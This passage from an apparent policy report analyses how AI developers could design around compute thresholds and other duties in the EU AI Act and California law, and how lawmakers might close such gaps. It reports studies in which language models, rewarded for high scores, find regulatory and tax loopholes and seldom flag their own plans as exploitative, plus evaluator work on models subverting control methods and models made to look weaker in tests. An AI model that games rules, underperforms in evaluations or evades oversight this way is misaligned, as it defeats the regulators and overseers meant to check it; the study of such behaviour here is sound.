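Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the point at which fine-tuning becomes retraining. They took a 2% fall in a model's prediction error as the smallest improvement reliably distinguishable from chance. In the scaling results they used, error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so a 2% fall takes about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). They rounded this to 15% and proposed counting fine-tuning above that level.

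The calculation shows when an improvement becomes measurable, not when a model becomes more dangerous. The paper also acknowledges that one method drastically improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, so a 15% rule could miss important changes. This matters less for the current laws, since the EU and California both count a developer's own fine-tuning.

#### Model reuse

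In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, use trained systems to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a new system learns by trial and reward. All three save compute because some of the learning has already taken place. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at up to about tenfold.

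The evidence for that figure is mixed. One result supports it: a kickstarted system matched a system trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Some of the distillation examples show only that a student was much smaller than its teacher, and a smaller model may also be less capable. In an experiment that compared performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained normally, a 2.5-fold reduction.

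#### Model expansion

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and then continue training. This takes less computation than training the larger model from scratch because part of it is already trained. Estimates of the reduction range from 20% to 76%. At 76%, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP.

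The top of that range comes from an image classifier. In the same study, the savings for two language models were 39% and 60%. These models were tiny compared with those AI safety laws cover, so it is uncertain whether savings this large would appear near a threshold.

#### Extra computation at the time of use

The other technique uses more computation to answer each request, without changing training. A model can work on a question for longer, or produce many answers from which the system picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training computation. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers, even more computation per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

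In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in computation at the time of use improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training computation. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation at the time of use would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord's rule agrees fairly well with the hundredfold estimate, but both draw on the same 2023 analysis, which Villalobos co-wrote, so the agreement is not strong confirmation.

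There are two practical limits. Many methods stop improving after a certain amount of extra computation, although Ord reports that AI companies were raising that ceiling quickly. The developer also pays for the extra computation every time somebody uses the model, but pays for training only once. A company that made each answer 1,000 times as expensive just to stay below a threshold would soon lose money, unless it needed the extra ability for only a few valuable tasks.

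Separate models can also work together. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a system of six openly available models that received one another's answers and outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chatbot replies. The EU guidelines count the training compute of models whose weights a developer merges, but the six models only exchanged text.

The entries below show how current laws would treat each of the four techniques. The California entries are based on a reading of the statute's wording, which no court has interpreted.

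| Technique | EU total | California total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counted | Counted |
| Distillation from a teacher | Teacher's training not counted, but private data it generates is | Teacher's training probably not counted |
| Model expansion | Both stages counted | Both stages probably counted |
| Extra computation at the time of use | Not counted | Not counted |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) describes computation at the time of use as the loophole that researchers have identified most clearly and lawmakers have addressed least. The EU counts this computation when a developer uses the resulting answers as private training data, but not when the model is answering a customer.

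### A worked example of distillation

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains a student model on its outputs with 5 × 10^24. The total, 9 × 10^24, is below the EU threshold even if both runs count. If the teacher makes the student's training ten times as efficient, the student will match a model trained from scratch with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold.

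The tenfold saving is the most doubtful assumption. This student would have to far surpass its teacher, but most of the large savings came from new systems that only matched old ones. For reincarnation, the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos cite found savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier system but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. At the lower rates, the student would match a model trained with 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would still reach the EU line but by a much smaller margin.

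The example also leaves out the computation used to generate the student's training data with the teacher. Common language models use about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in training and about two when generating text. If the teacher is as large as the student and generates all of its training data, this adds a third of 5 × 10^24, or about 1.7 × 10^24. Under the European Commission's method, the provider would then report about 6.7 × 10^24, because the teacher's own training does not count. If it did count, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

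The rule on discarded data could change the result. If the teacher model generated ten drafts for every one the developer kept, producing the drafts alone would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to report roughly 2.2 × 10^25. A developer that selects heavily from private data may therefore cross the threshold even though its student model looks small.

If the total stays below the threshold, the EU can still use the other two routes in Article 51. Harned points out that tests could show the student to have high-impact capabilities. But the Commission measures those against the most advanced current models, so the standard rises over time. A student as capable as a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been close to the most advanced models in 2024 but may be well behind them now. It could then fall outside the capability test, while an equally capable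 model trained in the ordinary way would still be covered by the compute presumption unless its provider rebutted it.

California's law would not cover either model, because both were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the amendments, would not have covered them either. It expressly covered some distilled models, but only if the teacher model was above the threshold.

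A developer could also train the teacher above the EU line and never release it, making it what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" model. The student's total would still leave out the teacher's training, but the teacher might have duties of its own. The Commission treats a model as on the EU market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. Making the student could arguably count as such a process, though nobody has tested that reading.

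### Three kinds of avoision under the AI Act

Compute is only one of the facts that determine a company's duties under the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes forms of avoision that would make economic sense for a firm and sorts them into three tiers by how much of the Act the firm tries to escape.

A firm could try to stay outside the Act altogether by arguing that its software is not an AI system. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with some autonomy, so the firm could present its software as giving advice that an employee is free to ignore, and argue that the employee makes the decision. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the risk to the person affected may be much the same.

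**Exemptions.** The Act exempts open-source models from some duties because they help other developers. A company could claim the exemption while releasing a model under terms that make it little use to others. The European Commission's guidelines, published a month after the paper, partly prevent this. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, and models with systemic risk cannot use the exemption.

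**Categories.** A firm can accept that the EU AI Act applies to it but seek a category with lighter duties. For example, software designed for schools can count as high-risk. A company could instead describe its product as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools, and reach the same pupils with fewer obligations. This has little value for now because the EU has postponed the relevant high-risk rules until December 2027.

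Staying below 10^25 FLOP also belongs in the third tier. The capability test does not fully solve that problem, because a company that wants a lower classification has a reason to make its model look weaker in evaluations than it is.

The scope example depends most on how judges read the law. A court that considered the Act's purpose, as Justice Breyer considered the Copyright Act's in Aereo, would probably give little weight to an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. The Act's preamble would support that reading, since it gives preventing circumvention as a reason for covering some companies outside the EU. Yew and colleagues accept that courts may make some of the strategies they describe implausible.

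### Duties that developers word themselves

Some of the most important duties in California's law depend on the developer's own wording. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do in response. The state does not approve the framework in advance, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework as published.

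The developer therefore writes part of the rule it must obey. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model gives "significant" help with a cyberattack. If its next model gives such help, the developer can add the safeguards or argue that the help was not significant. It can also rewrite the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Disputing the significance of the help and rewriting the promise require no engineering, so either option costs less than any of the compute techniques.

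Vague wording is also risky for the developer, since prosecutors can propose their own reading of it. A precise promise is easier to enforce but also easier to design around, and a company that knows its next model can choose precise terms that suit it. The law forbids false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The outcome of a dispute over an ambiguous promise would probably depend on that exemption, and on what employees had written to each other about the promise before the release.

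The EU leaves developers less discretion. Providers can follow a code of practice that the European Commission has assessed as adequate, or use other measures and persuade the Commission that they are good enough. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following a formal EU standard would. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. A provider also cannot leave the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

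### Possible workarounds and observed behaviour

Nvidia announced chips that met the export limits and said it had designed them to do so. No comparable case has emerged for compute thresholds. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that avoision (conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion) under the AI Act was little documented, and they supported many of their predictions with examples from other areas of law. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, so companies had little to avoid before then.

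Developers use all four techniques, but for ordinary reasons. Distilled models are cheaper to run, fine-tuning makes models more useful, and extra computation gives better answers to hard questions. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell by a factor of about four each year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware, which does not change the number of operations, and the rest came from better methods, which reduce it.

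Even modest progress of this kind moves models below a fixed compute threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would take 7.5 × 10^24 two years later. It would be as capable as before but fall below the EU threshold, even if its developer wasn't trying to avoid the law. A rule based only on compute would therefore not cover it.

Motive would also be harder to prove than it was with Aereo's antennas, because a developer could easily justify distilling a model without mentioning the AI Act. An internal message setting a compute budget just below 10^25 for legal reasons would be stronger evidence, as would a costly design choice that made sense only because of the threshold.

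The leading companies probably have little incentive to stay below the EU threshold, because they compete to build the most capable models and exceed it easily. The incentive is stronger for a company whose next model would fall just above the threshold, but even then the direct saving may be small. Harned quotes a rough estimate of $7 million to $10 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, while Yew and colleagues cite compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, or around 5% of the training cost. Neither figure is recent, and the second may not cover all the duties of a systemic-risk model's provider. A company might also care more about avoiding scrutiny or delay than about the direct cost.

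A company could instead report a false total or hide a training run, but that would be concealment rather than a design-around. The EU relies largely on providers to estimate their own compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. If regulators cannot check the totals, they may struggle to tell whether a model really stayed below the threshold.

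## Closing gaps in AI safety rules: methods and costs

Lawmakers have several ways to make a safety rule harder to design around, and most already appear in existing statutes. Each has a drawback, usually that it leaves companies that mean to comply less certain what the rule requires. Whether a method is worth its drawback depends partly on who enforces the rule and what happens when the rule fails, and AI safety differs from copyright on both points.

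### How safety enforcement differs from copyright litigation

Copyright owners usually sue once a product exists, and a judge then decides whether it was lawful all along. Regulators mostly set duties beforehand. An agency can change a rule without waiting for a lawsuit, as the Commerce Department did with its chip limits. But engineers can design products to just meet a published number, and a new number normally applies only to future conduct.

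AI regulators have an advantage over the record companies, at least for now, because they have few companies to oversee. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten American companies that develop the most advanced systems in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. An agency can get to know each of these companies, which record companies could never do with the programmers who wrote file-sharing software. Regulators will lose this advantage if small developers learn to reproduce dangerous abilities cheaply.

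Enforcement is a bigger problem. Copyright owners watch the market because they lose money when they miss infringement. Studios and networks sued Cablevision before its remote recorder had launched, and studios sued Zediva a month after it opened. Nobody has a similar reason to notice that a model's training compute is just below a legal threshold. The public is at risk but can't see the figure, and the agency relies largely on the developer to report it. An agency's one advantage over a private plaintiff is that a law can let it demand information before anyone is harmed.

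Money can also repair most copyright losses. If a court takes two years to reject a service like Aereo, the broadcasters can claim damages for those two years, provided the defendant can pay. No payment would reverse an epidemic started with a model's help. A two-year workaround may therefore be tolerable in copyright but disastrous in AI safety. This is a good reason to act early and to accept some rules that turn out to be too broad. It doesn't justify all of them, because nobody knows how likely such disasters are, while an overly broad rule does harm immediately.

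### A presumption with a power to designate

The compute threshold in the EU AI Act is a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below it, so a developer that stays just under the threshold may still face the extra duties. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, test results and number of users.

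A copyright law of this kind might have presumed that any service with a central index controlled its users' copying, and let the Copyright Office designate other services with the same effect. The Office could then have designated Grokster within months, and copyright owners would not have had to wait until 2005 for the Supreme Court to rule. But Grokster could not block its users, so it would have had to rebuild its software to carry out a duty to police them. A regulator would have similar trouble with an AI developer that had already released its model for anyone to download.

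Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Supporters don't claim that a threshold measures danger. Regulators would require tests of every model above it and restrict a model only if the tests found something dangerous. Without a filter, they would have to require tests of every new model, which would burden start-ups and mostly find nothing. Other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release, when it may be too late.

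Dean Ball had criticised such thresholds earlier that year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, and Ball accepts that this distorts their behaviour, but companies generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is an expense that every developer already wants to reduce, so a threshold gives them another reason to use less of it.

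Both arguments can be right. New dangers may well appear first in the models that use the most compute, where a filter would find them, but later models will reach the same abilities with less compute, and the filter will miss those models. The Transformer article leaves open whether thresholds should eventually fall to deal with this.

Designation could cover those cheaper models, but only if the regulator has evidence of what they can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers will have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if those abilities bring extra duties. Napster's co-founder likewise saw an advantage in ignorance. A law can require tests above the threshold, but a company below it may still prefer not to find out what its models can do.

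### Thresholds that an agency can change

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency revise the bill's compute threshold. At first the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From January 2027 the agency could have changed the number of operations but not the $100 million, which would have risen only with inflation (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*).

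The fixed sum would have severely limited the agency. In 2023, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so if prices later fell, models just over the compute threshold would have cost too little to meet the cost threshold. However far the agency lowered the compute threshold, the rule would not have covered a capable model that cost $60 million.

Cablevision's buffers show another limit of this method. Judge Walker held that 1.2 seconds was too short for buffered data to count as a copy, but he declined to set a general limit. If an agency had set the limit at one second, Cablevision would have failed to meet it. But one of its two buffers already held only 0.1 seconds of each channel, so the company could perhaps have shortened the longer one without subscribers noticing. Updating a number does little good if companies can meet each new version without changing anything that matters to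 the people the law protects.

The agency also has to use its power. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The agency must also keep deciding what counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include failed training runs, or the work of an AI system that found a more efficient design for its successor. Two states could use the same threshold, answer these questions differently and end up regulating different models.

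### Duties attached to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. California's revenue test is similar, but a spending test would also cover a start-up that has raised billions and sold very little.

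A company's duties would then not depend on how it trained a particular model, so most techniques for staying below a compute threshold would no longer help it avoid them. The company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training or using, so a regulator would not have to decide when an improved model counts as a new one. The duties could also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, and two models that are dangerous only in combination.

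A developer could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with this tactic in other areas. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such a split to be conspicuous because there are so few frontier developers. Their own wording may be easier to exploit, because it covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, roughly human-level reasoning, and a company could argue that much of its budget went on narrower products.

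A size test would have missed Zediva, a tiny company that rented out DVD players from a data centre, because any spending threshold high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups would have exempted it too. Most of the copyright designs that judges rejected came from small companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the same could happen in AI if models well behind the frontier became dangerous. Such models might be cheap to train. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers only the reported training, but it is far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for that situation, though they think rules for the leading companies would still be necessary.

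### General anti-avoidance clauses

Tax officials and courts have the most experience with people who follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Section 7701(o) of the US tax code, which Congress added in 2010, requires a transaction to meet two conditions when courts apply the "economic substance" doctrine. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A taxpayer who fails this test pays a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the return did not disclose the relevant facts.

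Aereo would probably have failed a copyright version of this test. Its separate antennas changed nothing for viewers, and the only convincing reason for them was legal. A court could have treated them as one shared antenna.

But a general clause would probably have ruled out Cablevision's service too, because its separate recordings had no convincing purpose apart from avoiding copyright liability. The Second Circuit approved that service, and Josh Lerner's evidence suggests that it encouraged some investment in cloud computing. Whether ruling it out would be a drawback depends on what one thinks of the Cablevision decision.

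The clause might achieve little in AI. Distilling a large model into a small one gives the developer a product that is cheaper to run, which is both a real change and a substantial purpose. The same is true of most ways to save training compute. The clause would mainly catch odd arrangements, such as two linked companies dividing a training run for no commercial reason. The heavier penalty for secrecy may be more useful to borrow. A safety law could require developers to disclose any model that came close to a threshold and explain how they kept it below.

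The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 is more limited. It applies only if a tax arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. These limits protect ordinary tax planning but make the rule slower and harder to use. An AI regulator may not have much time if a dangerous model is already in use.

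### Liability for intent

A law can also punish the purpose behind a design. American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit into smaller amounts to evade the report, even if the money was honestly earned. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had done this, because prosecutors had not proved he knew that evading the report this way was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

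A similar safety law could forbid developers to divide or limit a training run in order to avoid their duties. Doing so would then no longer protect a company whose staff had written down that purpose. Internal messages were also decisive in *Grokster*, although there they showed an intent to encourage infringement.

But a purpose test can punish the wrong people. Google very probably withheld parts of each book to stay within fair use, and the restriction protected authors. A law against changing a product for legal reasons would discourage such restrictions unless it exempted changes that reduce the harm. A model's danger also doesn't depend on its developer's motives. Two companies could train identical models just below a threshold, one to save money and the other to escape the law, and only the second would be liable.

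The worst drawback may be that employees write less candidly. The public lost little if this happened at file-sharing companies after *Grokster*. But AI developers need their staff to write frankly about what a model might do and which rules apply to it, and a company that fears its messages will be used against it will want fewer of them.

### Inspection inside the company

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. In the United States, outsiders' access depends largely on what developers agree to.

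Two developers have recently agreed to more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

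Anthropic used that power three weeks later on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

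OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) outlines a plan for six people to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

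Critics thought this was much less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, when he too spoke of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

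Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily. He thinks it plausibly meets the company's commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He does not think it meets Altman's personal pledge. Nobody had defined "employee-like access", so OpenAI could offer a narrower version without clearly breaking its word. A statute requiring access would have to specify which records, systems and staff it covered.

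Evaluators with this kind of access can find things that public reports leave out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses dangers that arise while the company is still using it internally, as well as weaknesses in the company's procedures. An evaluator inside the company might also find a large unreleased model whose outputs the company used to train a smaller one, or a message in which someone set a compute budget just below a legal threshold.

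Inspection works better against companies that hide what they do than against those that openly design around a rule. Official tests of Aereo's antennas before launch would not have settled the dispute, because the judges disagreed about the law, not the equipment. Inspection is also weaker when access is voluntary, because the company can decline to renew it, which gives an evaluator that wants to return a reason to avoid conflict.

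### The case against broad standards

Designation, anti-avoidance clauses and purpose tests all give officials or judges more discretion. A developer could object to a duty that applied to any model "equivalent" to the most advanced ones, much as Justice Scalia objected to the majority's comparison with cable in *Aereo*. People should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, especially if the penalty is large. Vagueness also hurts an honest company more than one that was going to take the risk anyway.

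Uncertainty can also discourage investment, as venture capitalists told the Supreme Court in *Grokster*. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found Europe's data protection law led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store. That law uses many broad standards, but it also brought paperwork and heavy fines, so vagueness explains at most part of the effect. Some of the apps may have left because they could not operate without misusing people's data, which the law was meant to prevent.

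Enforcement is likely to be uneven as well. An agency with a small staff has to choose whom to pursue, and a vague standard makes it easier to pursue a company that is out of political favour. Large companies can ask officials what they want, but this may not help much. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's statements in December 2023 left Nvidia unsure what officials wanted, and a start-up would have had even less guidance.

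Lawmakers can reduce these problems without giving up standards. A developer could ask for a binding opinion before training a model, as taxpayers can before some transactions. An independent panel could review each designation. A new interpretation could apply only to future conduct, although companies would then keep whatever they had gained from the gap, as Nvidia did. Lawmakers could also keep a numerical threshold for ordinary cases and allow judgment only near it, where a developer already has reason to be careful.

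### AI systems that look for loopholes

Finding a good loophole has usually required expensive specialists. If AI systems can do this work cheaply, many more companies will be able to design around rules, and they may do it in less than the month Nvidia took to announce the A800.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues tested this with 72 simulated sets of rules. They made 32 of these by taking real regulations and removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model read the rules and the scoring method and wrote plans for getting a high score. A second model worked out what each plan would achieve, and training rewarded the plans that did best. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever that model found one, the system added a rule against it and continued.

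The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the real loopholes, but the same model found 53.75% without the training when it produced many plans. All of these loopholes were public, so descriptions of them may have been in the data the model learned from. In 20 invented worlds with planted loopholes, where memory should have helped less, the trained model found 52% and the untrained one nearly 61%. The experiment is better evidence that an ordinary language model can find loopholes than that the training makes it much better at finding them.

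The results after the loopholes were closed are more worrying for regulators. Liu and colleagues continued the process for 100 rounds on five sets of rules. The best scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Many of its later plans reused the same trick, adjusted to fit the wording of the new rule, much as Nvidia adjusted its chips. When asked to judge its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. The simulation leaves out lawyers, judges and public anger, and Liu and colleagues present it as evidence of a mechanism, not a forecast of real damage.

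In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave two 2024 language models the legal texts and goals behind 36 known tax schemes and asked each model for one strategy per scheme. A tax lawyer judged that 18 of the 72 strategies would work. One, from OpenAI's o1-preview, appeared to be new. It used a shared trust fund to give one investor most of the loss from a pair of opposite bets while the other investors took most of the gain.

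Models were worse at recognising schemes that would fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme so that it could not work, and three stronger models from 2025 still judged between 12 and 20 of the 36 altered schemes viable. A company that relied on these models would have needed a lawyer to check the results. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are better read as a minimum level of ability than as a description of current systems.

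### Cheaper drafting and compliance

Regulators can use the same tools. Liu and colleagues suggest using them to test a rule before it takes effect, with experts checking the results. In one of their simulations, on the American law on generic medicines, the model first found a gap that had let makers of brand-name drugs delay a competitor repeatedly until Congress closed it in 2003. It then found practices that bills still before Congress would restrict. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their schemes to researchers at the US tax authority and published only five.

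Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles propose in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) that governments or outside groups could simulate every new law and publish any loopholes they find. Their prototype worked on a complex example, but the law had to be written as formal rules that a computer could follow, and the language models they tried could not translate legal text into that form well enough.

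It is unclear whether regulators or companies will gain more from these tools. A regulator can test a draft before any company sees it. But a company needs only one good loophole, while the regulator has to find all the serious ones, and it cannot know what techniques developers will invent later. Faster drafting doesn't shorten a public consultation or a vote in Congress, so an agency that can amend its own rules will benefit more than a legislature will.

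AI should also make compliance cheaper, which would weaken the motive for designing around a rule. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the work that safety laws require, such as running standard tests, looking for weaknesses in other models, monitoring incidents and writing reports. They expect some burdens to remain. Some tests need human participants, data centres still need guards, and software cannot shorten the wait if a law makes developers hold a model for six months before release. A company that mainly wants to avoid delay or scrutiny would therefore still have a reason to stay below a threshold.

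O'Keefe and Frazier also propose that some laws should take effect only once compliance is cheap. In their example, the US commerce secretary would first have to find that an automated tool could identify the models covered by the law, with error rates of no more than 1% and a price of no more than $10,000 a model. This would protect small developers from rules that only large ones could afford to follow. They acknowledge that models might gain the dangerous ability that the law addresses before the tool exists. The companies best able to build the tool are also likely to be the ones the law would regulate, and they could delay the law by not building it.
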